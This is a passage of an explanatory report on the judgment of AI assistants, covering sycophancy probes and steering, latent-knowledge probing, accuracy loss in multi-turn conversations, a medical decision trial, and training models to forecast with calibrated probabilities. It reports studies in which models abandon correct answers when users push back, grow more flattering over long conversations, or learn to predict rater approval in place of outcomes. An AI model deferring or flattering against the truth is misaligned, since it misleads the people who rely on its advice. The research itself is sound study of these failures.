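When an assistant drops a correct answer because the user doubts it, the network may still represent that answer while some other process overrides it, or the user's message may have changed what the model represents as correct. In Genadi and colleagues' steering experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was right 51.2% of the time before the user's challenge. After the challenge, it was right 37.2% of the time without steering and 49.3% with it. By the published figures, the whole gain came from the model keeping correct first answers that it would otherwise have dropped. Steering adds no facts, so this fits the idea that the correct answer was still available.

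Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, but only about 5 of the 11 points came from keeping correct first answers. The other 6 came from correcting wrong ones, which resistance to the user alone can't explain.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier research, which makes models more accurate on the same kind of question. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made it more accurate both before and after the challenge but hardly changed how often it abandoned correct answers. The two directions had an average similarity of −0.22. Deferring to the user therefore seems to involve a process at least partly separate from the one that determines accuracy.

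This account applies only when there is a correct answer for the model to abandon. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, also studied cases without a correct answer. In their factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user pushes back, and the assistant may then accept the claim. In their opinion conversations, the assistant starts out neutral and may end up endorsing the user's view. They trained a probe on one type of conversation and tested it on the other. The table shows the probes' discrimination scores, where 50% is no better than guessing.

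| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 98% | 91% |
| Factual | Opinion | 91% | 61% |
| Opinion | Opinion | 93% | 92% |
| Opinion | Factual | 87% | 70% |

In Gemma, surrender on facts and surrender on opinions look like one behaviour, and their steering directions were nearly the same (a similarity of 0.84). In Llama, a probe that detects surrender on facts barely detects surrender on opinions, and the two directions had a similarity of −0.11. Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the finished reply, so their probes could recognise sycophancy that had already happened. The directions also have some influence on the replies. In Llama, steering along separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

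Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They gave 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma 2 9B, each with a system prompt describing one of these personalities. A language model that read only the replies identified the type of sycophancy 57.8% of the time, while probes on Gemma's activations identified it 100% of the time from the fourteenth layer on.

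But the prompts described different personalities, so the activations were bound to differ, and a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personalities, using situations to bring out each type, and the probes were still 96.7% accurate. The situations also had to be worded differently, and the researchers concede that the probes may be detecting patterns in the text. Removing the directions specific to each type changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, and all three types shared one dominant direction. Together, these results are about as consistent with a single tendency to agree, plus traces of whatever prompted it, as with three separate processes.

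The results from Llama matter more for the bakery owner than the number of processes. Her question combines checkable claims about rents with a hope that her plan is good. A fix that stops a model from backing down on facts may do little to change how enthusiastically it responds to her plan.

### Whether a probe can find a belief

Training a probe requires answers that people already know, which rules out the questions where a model's hidden judgment would be most valuable. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It writes two versions of each question, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and looks for a direction in the activations that treats them as opposites. If *p*⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and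 *p*⁻ the probability that it gives to the "No" version, the method minimizes the average over all pairs of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from giving both versions 50%. The hope is that very few properties of a text other than truth behave this way.

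Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many other properties behave the same way. For example, a probe could mark "Yes" as true whenever the question mentions an animal and "No" as true whenever it doesn't. For a question about horses, *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0, and for a question about bridges the values are swapped. Both terms are zero in either case, so the probe gets a perfect score without detecting whether the answers are true.

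The property that contrast-consistent search finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations. The method first removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method then relies on the next most prominent feature being knowledge, which it may not be.

Labelled probes such as Gekhman and colleagues' avoid this problem because the labels specify the property, but they have a related one. On questions with known answers, "this is true" and "a well-informed person would say this" nearly always get the same label, so the training data don't determine which one a probe learns. They differ on questions that well-informed people get wrong, where nobody has reliable labels to check the probe against.

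In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search and an earlier probe trained on labelled statements. Both failed to generalize in basic ways, for example to statements containing a negation, which makes the properties they detect poor candidates for beliefs.

A deeper objection is that a language model may have no opinion of its own. A base model learns to continue text by all sorts of writers, so it has to represent what a particular writer would say, including the mistakes. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. On this view, a probe on the bakery conversation would read what this character thinks of the plan, a prompt that introduced a sceptical accountant would produce a different reading, and neither would be the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods without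 labels to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. Role-play also causes trouble for probes meant to detect lying, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

One defense of latent judgment comes from Levinstein and Herrmann, who are equally critical of arguments that language models can't have beliefs. They argue that a system that learns only to predict text may predict better if it keeps track of what is true, because much of the text describes the same world. Better probes could show whether a given model does this.

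Another reply is that the characters exist but don't make a probe useless. To play a character who gives wrong answers on purpose, the network still has to represent something about the right ones. If a probe's reading stays the same when the prompt switches from a cheerful assistant to a sceptical accountant, it probably reflects something that underlies both characters, whereas a reading that changes with the character does not. The dispute can therefore be tested, though the result could differ for each kind of question, as the sycophancy probes differed for each model.

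The most modest reply is to stop calling what a probe finds a "belief". A probe that predicts which answers are right on new questions is useful whatever it has found, just as a correction fitted to past forecasts is useful. The MASK benchmark similarly uses "belief" to mean only a consistent answer to neutral questions, and Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as a ranking. This position is the easiest to defend, but it gives up the claim that the model was withholding something.

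### Questions without labels

These experiments used trivia, exam questions, school science and mathematics, along with conversations in which a user wanted agreement. None of them tested strategic judgment, such as whether a plan will work or which of two policies is wiser. The models that researchers probed or steered had 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. Companies don't release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can't run the same tests on them.

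One workaround is to train a probe on questions that have answers and apply it to questions that don't, but results on transfer are mixed. Miao and Ungar's direction for stated confidence, derived from mathematics problems, also worked on general knowledge, but it controls how confident a model says it is and doesn't show whether that confidence is justified. Genadi and colleagues' steering reduced the rate at which Gemma abandoned its answers from 52.0% to 44.4% on exam questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on school science questions. A probe trained on factual questions in Llama scored 61% on opinions.

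Forecasts would be a better place to start, because their outcomes eventually become known. Researchers could record a model's activations while it answers thousands of questions about the future. Once the outcomes are known, they could train a probe on half of the questions and test whether it predicts the other half more accurately than the model's written probabilities. If it did, the activations would contain information missing from the written forecasts. The probe would also need to beat a Platt-scaled version of those forecasts, since this statistical correction already recovers some accuracy without using the activations.

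Even a successful probe would be hard to interpret in the bakery's case. Suppose researchers trained one on the outcomes of thousands of small businesses, and it gave the second shop a 20% chance of success. The probe would use the model's representation of the plan, with weights learned from the business outcomes to turn that representation into a probability. The owner would have a better forecast than "could well succeed", but the researchers could not tell whether they had uncovered the assistant's opinion or built a new forecaster on top of it.

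## What people get in ordinary use

The bakery owner types a question into an app, without a probe or a team of forecasting agents. The company behind the app decides which model answers and how long it reasons first. She leaves out some facts, adds others in later messages, and acts on only part of the reply. Each of these steps can leave her with a worse judgment than the company's models could have given her.

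### Which model answers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

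These figures count people, not questions, and someone who only wants a recipe loses little by getting the fast model. But the increase shows how much the default matters, since almost no free users chose a reasoning model when they had to pick it from a menu.

The router lasted four months for free users. OpenAI removed it for them and for subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, in an update dated 11 December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. GPT-5.2 Instant then became the default for both groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites WIRED's report on the reasons. A source told WIRED that fewer people used ChatGPT each day because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. As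 with flattery, users' immediate preferences influenced the product's default.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users a Think button and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much thought goes into each answer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a billion weekly users. Like the old menu, the Think button leaves the choice to the user, but it is easier to find.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free and Go users and GPT-6 Sol as the model for other paying users. In ordinary chat, only the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. Test results for Astra therefore describe a model that most ChatGPT users never talk to.

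People who get the cheaper model may see only modestly more errors on questions of fact. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, replies with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. By those figures, Luna made such errors about a fifth more often than Sol. The test doesn't measure what the Think button adds.

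Extra effort and scaffolds can matter more in forecasting, as the Metaculus tournaments showed. But the bakery owner has no scaffold and has to ask for the extra effort.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often spread a request over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) studied how requests develop in real conversations and checked its results on a second sample. In about half of the conversations, some element of the request appeared only in earlier messages. The last message typically contained about a third of the request's wording. An assistant therefore often has to combine several messages to work out what the person wants.

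In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models handle requests whose details arrive over several messages. They took 600 requests with checkable answers and split each into small pieces. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one more fact per message.

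Each model saw every request in three forms: as the original text, as a bullet list of the same pieces in one message, and as a conversation. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each combination ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. A program or a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Original request | Bullet list | Spread over messages |
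|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse in conversation on every task. Scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value, whereas the bullet list lowered scores by only about 5%, so the splitting itself lost little information. The paper also describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, or 25 points. The 39% is an average of relative losses, so a drop from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts as much as a halving on any other task.

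The models could still do the tasks, but their scores varied much more in conversation. For each request, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentile scores across ten runs. The 90th percentile score was only 16% lower in conversation than with the original request, but the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Someone who has the conversation once may get a result near either end. Setting the models to choose their words as predictably as possible did not solve this, because one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

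Laban and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models answering too early. Once the user asking about Jay has given the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60, a model can already answer three hours. The user mentions the melting only in the last message, and it makes the right answer five hours. A model that has already answered three hours tends to build on that reply, including assumptions the user never made. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell as much as that of the others, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

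In one experiment, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every piece of information in a single message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation. The final message contained the same facts both times, so the difference of about 14 points comes from the earlier conversation.

A conversation in which each message adds one fact is an extreme case. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, the last message added a new element in only about 18% of conversations. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when Laban and colleagues split a request into just two messages. Translation did not suffer, because a model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones. Advice about a second shop is more like the snowball problem. If the owner mentions in her fourth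 message that the first shop lost money last year, this should change the whole assessment. However, the study did not test advice or any other open-ended task.

### Newer models in long conversations

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026), which compares each model with its own single-message performance, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns.

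A search tool doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) spread benchmark questions over conversations with search-assisted models, which were less accurate and less reliable than when they got the whole question at once. Some lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded the question as conversational clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them in later turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy, so the loss is avoidable.

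The best model for a single question may be a poor choice for a conversation. *SCB* (2026) tested four older commercial voice systems. They scored 5 to 25 points lower when the pieces of a request came over several turns than when the same pieces came together. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the original requests, with 85%, but scored 55% in conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime scored 70% on the original requests and 76.6% in conversation.

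Evidence on current models that use tools is harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups, and every model tested did better on the opening request. But the automated judge was not given the results of earlier tool calls, so it may have marked down correct answers that relied on them.

The assistant's manner can also change during a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write replies at each point of real conversations, and checked the replies for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in continued conversations, mainly because their tone became flattering and their speech deliberately humanlike far more often. Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on opening messages and fifth in continued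 conversations, so Anthropic seems to have narrowed this gap. Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, judged the replies. If the bakery owner's conversation runs to twenty messages, a test of first replies may understate how much flattery she gets.

### A trial with medical decisions

All these tests used simulated users or saved conversations. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how real people make decisions with an assistant's help. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different assistant (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web). People in the fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

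Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical cases, written as if the participant were the patient. Each group gave 600 responses. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to choose it. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the list.

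The researchers also gave the cases and questions directly to the models and later searched the participants' conversations for the conditions the assistants had mentioned.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the whole case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

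Participants who used the assistants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to not quite half of cases. The assistants' users chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average. They mentioned one in 69% of conversations with users, and at most about 35% of users' final answers included one. About 26 points were therefore lost before the assistant named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 after. The scoring may exaggerate both gaps, because a model that lists several possibilities has more chances of a match than a participant, and participants named 1.33 conditions on average. On the choice of action, where everyone gives one answer, the models alone were right only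 56% of the time and their users about 43%, a much smaller loss.

Part of the first loss came from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the information needed, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The cases deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide for themselves what mattered, as patients do. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left the assistant little room to suggest anything else.

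The assistants also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the assistant gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One reply correctly advised emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

The second loss happened between the assistant's reply and the participant's decision. The assistants mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions that participants went on to name, 38.7% were correct, so someone picking at random from the assistants' suggestions would have done almost as well. The assistant's wording matters here because a reply that lists a migraine and a brain haemorrhage side by side gives a lay reader little help in choosing.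 One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but an assistant's confident wording is only weakly connected to its actual confidence.

Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add findings afterwards. This makes what people read matter more, because someone who stops at the first lines could miss a finding that changes the advice. The assistants in the trial did not work this way, so the trial doesn't measure that risk.

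The study ran from August to October 2024, and participants were paid £2.25 to judge symptoms they did not have. A frightened patient might give more detail and read more carefully, or might do the opposite. Newer models would do better on the cases on their own, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily help users, because how well a model did alone was a poor predictor of how well participants did with it. For some cases, the models scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions, while participants using them scored below 20%.

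Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models told to act as patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. In 26 of 30 combinations of case and model, they either always or never chose the right action, and their success in naming conditions did not predict that of real people. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' conversations also differs from real people, since it never forgets a fact or gives up. Laban and colleagues expect losses with real users to be larger, and Bean and colleagues' trial supports this, but the exact figure of 39% probably applies only to simulated conversations.

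### Requests for a blunter answer

A user who suspects an assistant of flattery may ask it to be blunt or choose a more direct style in the settings. This changes the wording, but the evidence on whether it improves the assistant's judgment is mostly indirect.

OpenAI's announcement of the August 2026 update compares two replies to a user who asks whether he can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model replies "Probably yes" and adds notes on wind, temperature and coastal mist. The newer one replies that he should stay dry, says there will be essentially no rain and mentions the headwind. OpenAI considers the second reply better because it answers the real question first. The second reply is easier to use, but both rely on the same forecast of no rain, and the second is clearer partly because it leaves out the warning about mist. OpenAI reports fewer factual errors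 from the update as a whole, but it had also trained the model to make better use of its sources, so the improvement can't be credited to the more direct style.

Two studies suggest that instructions change a model's tone more easily than its judgment. MetaFaith's instructions left accuracy almost unchanged, and the accuracy instruction in *FIGS* made models colder even to users who deserved support. Neither study tested a plain request to be blunt.

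In a simple test, researchers could collect business plans with known results, ask a model to rate each one with and without a request for bluntness, and compare the ratings. If the request lowers the ratings of bad plans more than those of good ones, it helps the model tell them apart, but if it lowers both by the same amount, it only changes the tone. The bakery owner can't tell which happened from one reply, because a harsh verdict on her plan would look the same either way. She can at least remove some of the model's reasons to please her by starting a new conversation, presenting the plan as someone else's, and asking for the probability that the shop makes a profit within two years.

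### Losses that training can repair

The loss over several messages comes largely from training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to hold back while a request was incomplete and then to answer as they would have if the full request had come in a single message. The models learned only from their own single-message answers, and this closed most of the gap, so they already had the ability and the further training made them use it in conversation. The evaluation used simulated conversations from Laban and colleagues, with about 100 requests per task, so it doesn't show how the models would do with real users.

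Ordinary training gives models little practice with conversations. *TurnWise* attributes the weak results of some open models to a lack of focus on conversations in their training. The machine-learning conference ICLR gave Laban and colleagues' paper an outstanding paper award in 2026, and the award committee pointed to the same mismatch between training data and use.

Product designers can work around the loss without retraining the model. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. An app could do this automatically. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* found that consolidating the conversation recovered all the lost accuracy for some search methods. Repeating all the earlier facts with each new message helped less, raising GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, because the model's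 earlier attempts stayed in the conversation.

The amount of reasoning is also a product decision. Free users lost the router in December 2025, and no change in the model's training would have brought it back. The router was slow and expensive, and keeping it would have meant fewer daily users or higher costs for OpenAI. Users can still turn on reasoning by tapping the Think button, if they know their question needs it.

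Better instructions for users are probably the weakest remedy for the facts people leave out, even though the omissions look like the user's fault. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them, and Bean and colleagues argue that medical chat assistants will need the same skill. An assistant trained to answer every message immediately does badly here for the same reason that it does badly on the snowball problem. If, before giving a verdict, it asked the bakery owner about her rent, her first shop's profits and how much she had to borrow, it would learn the facts she didn't think to mention, and it would have no encouraging first answer to defend.

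## Strategic questions that have no answer key

The best-tested ways to improve an assistant's judgment depend on questions with known answers. Platt scaling needs resolved forecasts to fit its two parameters, a probe needs examples that somebody has marked right or wrong, and training a model to state better probabilities needs known outcomes to base the rewards on. Averaging several runs doesn't require known answers, but researchers needed them to measure how much it helps. The bakery owner will know in two years whether her second shop made a profit, but a government that regulates a new technology may never find out whether waiting would have been wiser.

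### A reward for accurate probabilities

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about the future and gives it this reward for each forecast:

reward = 1 − (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model states and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. The reward is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast. If the event has a probability *q*, the model earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and 1 − *p*² the rest of the time. The average works out to

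1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The model has no control over *q*(1 − *q*). The last term is zero when *p* equals *q* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward by stating the true probability. The table shows this for a shop with a 20% chance of making a profit.

| Stated probability | Reward if it makes a profit | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
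| 5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The square is necessary because a reward of 1 minus the plain distance between *p* and *o* would average 0.8 − 0.6*p*, and the model would do best by saying 0%.

A single shop either makes a profit or doesn't, so *q* is the frequency of success among cases the model can't tell apart. If 1,000 plans look alike to the model and 200 succeed, the reward pushes its answer toward 20%. Training on this reward can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because the reward increases if the model learns to tell the plans apart. For example, if half of the plans have no chance and the other half have a 40% chance, the average reward rises from 0.84 to 0.88 when the model can separate the two groups.

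The algebra holds for any *o*, even one that measures the wrong thing. If the developer replaces the outcome with a rater's approval, the model scores highest by giving the probability that the rater will approve. If raters liked 70% of plans similar to the bakery owner's, the trained model would answer 70% and look perfectly calibrated against the raters' labels.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

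Scientific experiments can supply outcomes in large numbers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test called EDB-Bio from published biological data. Each question makes a claim from one of three fields:

- A drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- A line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow.
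- A genetic variant influences a human trait in a stated direction.

The researchers hid the experiment that tested the claim and showed the model up to 16 related results, some closely relevant and some irrelevant. The model then stated the probability that the hidden experiment supported the claim. The researchers chose 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions in each field so that half of the claims are true.

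One claim is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. In the evidence provided, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cells. A different drug had no significant effect on the gene in the stomach cells, and three other results are irrelevant. The claim turned out to be true.

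Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, along with Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, all called Ibis0, on the outcomes. Two state a probability in text, one after reasoning and one without, and learned from the reward in the derivation. The third is a classifier that outputs a number and learned from a logarithmic penalty. The table gives averages over the three fields. Discrimination (AUROC) is the chance that the model ranks a true claim above a false one.

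| Model | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 66% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 75% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 73% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 82% |

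Always answering 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both had worse average scores, although they ranked true claims above false ones about three times in four. Opus 5 beat 0.25 only on genetic variants, where it scored 0.202.

The paper calls the untrained models underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too low rather than too close to 50%. The models often gave low probabilities to claims that turned out to be true.

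There may be a good reason for this. Only about 9% of the drug measurements in the source data show a significant change, so it makes sense for a model to give a randomly chosen claim a low probability. But the researchers made half of the claims in the questions true, and the standard prompts did not mention this. Suppose a model assumes that 10% of claims are true and, after reading the evidence, gives one of them a 20% chance. If it had started from 50%, the same evidence would have led it to about 69%, because the odds would be nine times as high. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse, so a wrong starting point probably explains only part of the error.

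Platt scaling recovered most of the loss. For each field, the researchers fitted the method's two parameters on half of the test questions and applied them to the other half. Opus 5's score fell from 0.277 to 0.200, while its ranking of the claims hardly changed. The default answers therefore contained useful information on a badly distorted scale, as Plaut and colleagues found for exam questions. But the correction requires resolved questions from the same field, so, as Igoe and colleagues point out, it can't be used for a new kind of experiment with no past results.

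Training improved both the scale and the ranking. Some of the classifier's gain probably comes from a weakness in the data. People often inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a test question can concern a variant nearly equivalent to one in the training questions. The classifier scored best on genetic variants, where it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it received any evidence.

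### Choosing what to find out

Calibrated probabilities can also help with deciding which evidence to collect. For each possible experiment, a formula compares the current uncertainty with the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after seeing the result:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty afterwards

A 50% forecast has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the bakery owner's shop has a 20% chance of success, so the forecast has 0.722 bits of uncertainty. A customer survey would raise the estimate to 40% with probability one third and lower it to 10% otherwise. The average uncertainty after the survey would be 0.636 bits, so the survey's expected gain is about 0.09 bits.

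Igoe and colleagues gave each method a claim and 16 experiments with hidden results, which it could reveal one at a time. The formula, using Ibis0's probabilities, gained 0.155 bits from its first choice. Models asked to pick an experiment themselves gained at most 0.062 bits, and a random choice gained 0.023. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it did the picking. Its good probabilities helped only when a formula used them to choose. Similarly, the formula in Wang and colleagues' study made better use of a model's stated confidence than the model did.

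The comparison favours the formula, however, because the information gained was calculated from the Ibis0 classifier's probabilities, and the formula also relies on Ibis0. On another measure, the probability given to the correct answer as results came in, the formula did only slightly better than Opus 5.

### What carries over to a new field

For strategic questions, it matters most whether training a model on questions with known answers also improves its judgment on questions without them. Igoe and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on two fields and testing it on the third. They split each Brier score into calibration error and refinement, as FutureSearch did for its forecasting agents, and checked how much of the improvement from training on all three fields remained when the tested field was left out of training.

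| Field missing from training | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Refinement gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the calibration gain carried over, but almost none of the refinement gain did. Training on other fields had corrected the scale of the model's forecasts without teaching it which claims in the new field were true. In two of the three fields, the model still scored no better than someone who always says 50%.

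Even the calibration gain may not be general. All three fields had equal numbers of true and false claims, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. A model could learn that about half of the claims in this format are true, and it would then look better calibrated in any other field with the same even split. If only a fifth of second shops made a profit, that model would be too optimistic in advising the bakery owner.

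### Forecasters trained on real events

News also supplies outcomes, on subjects closer to strategy than gene activity is. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles published before a cutoff date. The questions covered politics, economics and business and resolved within days or weeks. Gemini 2.5 Flash used later articles to determine the answers. The reward was the logarithmic score, which also favours stating the true probability.

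They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, none of which appeared in training.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training helped far more than repeated sampling, and the trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters. The gain carried over from machine-written questions to human-written ones and to later events. This is easier than generalizing from drugs to genetic variants, because both sets of questions are about events in the news. It is also much easier than generalizing to advice about policies whose effects take years.

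An earlier experiment shows why this research needs a control group. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had small models write pairs of forecasts on the same question, then trained them to prefer whichever was closer to the outcome. One model, Phi-4, improved its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200. But a copy trained on randomly ranked pairs reached 0.214, so about a third of the gain did not depend on the outcomes. The researchers suspect that the copy learned from the news articles in its training text.

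Training that ranks forecasts by closeness to the outcome also favours forecasts more extreme than the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% beats a forecast of 70% seven times out of ten. The results of the other model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fit this. Its share of very good scores (below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33% of questions, while its share of very bad ones (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. More extreme forecasts did better on average in this test, but they might not on harder questions.

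*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to research questions as well as forecast their outcomes. The model could search the web, open pages and look up financial data, while filters were meant to block anything published after the question's cutoff. Training used the squared reward and 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved 7 to 90 days later. On 265 later questions, answered without seeing the market price, training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

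The paper reports that the trained model beat every leading model it tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. The test set excluded questions whose market price suggested they were nearly settled, which makes a low score harder to get. Still, none of the models showed that its research produced better forecasts on this set than always answering 50%.

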